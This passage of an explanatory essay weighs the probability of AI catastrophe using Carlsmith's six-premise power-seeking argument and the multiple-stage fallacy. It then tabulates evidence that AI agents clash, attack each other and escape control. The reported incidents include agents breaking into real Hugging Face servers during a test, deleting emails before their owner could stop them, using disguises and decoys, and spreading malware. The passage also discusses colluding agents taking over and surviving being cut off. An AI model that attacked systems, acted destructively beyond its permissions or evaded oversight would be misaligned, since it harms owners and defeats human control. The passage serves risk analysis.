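The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. His six premises concern AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks, and they cover the period up to 2070:

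| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
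| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. His method lets critics see exactly where they disagree. For example, someone who accepts all his original numbers except the 40 per cent for permanent loss of power, and lowers that to 10, would get a little over 1 per cent instead of 5.

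The main objection is that breaking an event into a long list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and they forget to raise the probabilities of later steps to reflect what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened.

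This can make a large difference. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to turn out very hard or fairly manageable. If it is hard, each of the six premises has a 95 per cent chance of holding. If it is manageable, each has a 45 per cent chance. Each premise then has a 70 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the six as if they were independent gives 12 per cent. But the true chance that all six hold is about 37 per cent, because they tend to hold or fail together. Once five have held, safety is almost certainly hard, so the sixth has about a 94 per cent chance of holding instead of 70.

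Carlsmith knew about this problem, and his method avoids it if the estimator updates at each step. People can also make the opposite mistake by telling a vivid two-step story that leaves out four other steps that could have failed, which is roughly Notch's complaint about the botnet.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability. They seem right about the final number, but multiplying the probabilities of the premises is still useful for finding the premise that matters most. If five premises each have a 90 per cent chance of being true and the sixth has a 10 per cent chance, the result is about 6 per cent, and evidence about the sixth could change it far more than evidence about any of the others.

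### Which premises have come true so far?

The evidence for the six premises is very uneven. The tests column includes the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, although the servers they broke into were real.

| Premise | Observed in ordinary use | Observed only in tests | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents with incompatible tasks meet | One clash over shared resources inside Anthropic | Claude agents with incompatible programming jobs | A serious clash between different owners' agents |
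| 2. Agents are able and willing to attack | Small harms, such as the change to the gym's waitlist | The break-in at Hugging Face; malware against other agents | An unprompted attack on another owner's agent in live use |
| 3. Clashes escalate | Disguises and decoys in the clash inside Anthropic | Fights that older Claude models failed to settle; war games | A spiral between companies' agents |
| 4. Attack outpaces defence, or people hand over decisions | Faster attacks by people using agents; slow repairs; limited automatic defence | Little beyond what ordinary use has shown | Defenders losing control because they delegated too much |
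| 5. People do not notice or stop it in time | Emails deleted before their owner could reach the computer | An attack that OpenAI missed for more than a week | People who notice a major attack but cannot stop it |
| 6. Agents survive being cut off, and the harm is large | Neither | Some of the skills that survival would need | An agent that survives on its own; large harm from agents acting without orders |

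The premise that agents survive being cut off has the least support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. No such agent is known to exist. A lasting takeover by colluding agents would require them to survive being cut off, so when one could happen depends largely on how quickly models get better at surviving without their developers, and on whether monitoring improves faster.

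A damaging fight between agents could come sooner, because it doesn't require any agent to survive for long. Today's models already have most of the necessary abilities. The main thing missing is regular contact between different companies' agents that have enough permissions to harm each other. When that happens depends less on the next model than on how quickly companies connect their agents and what they allow those agents to do.
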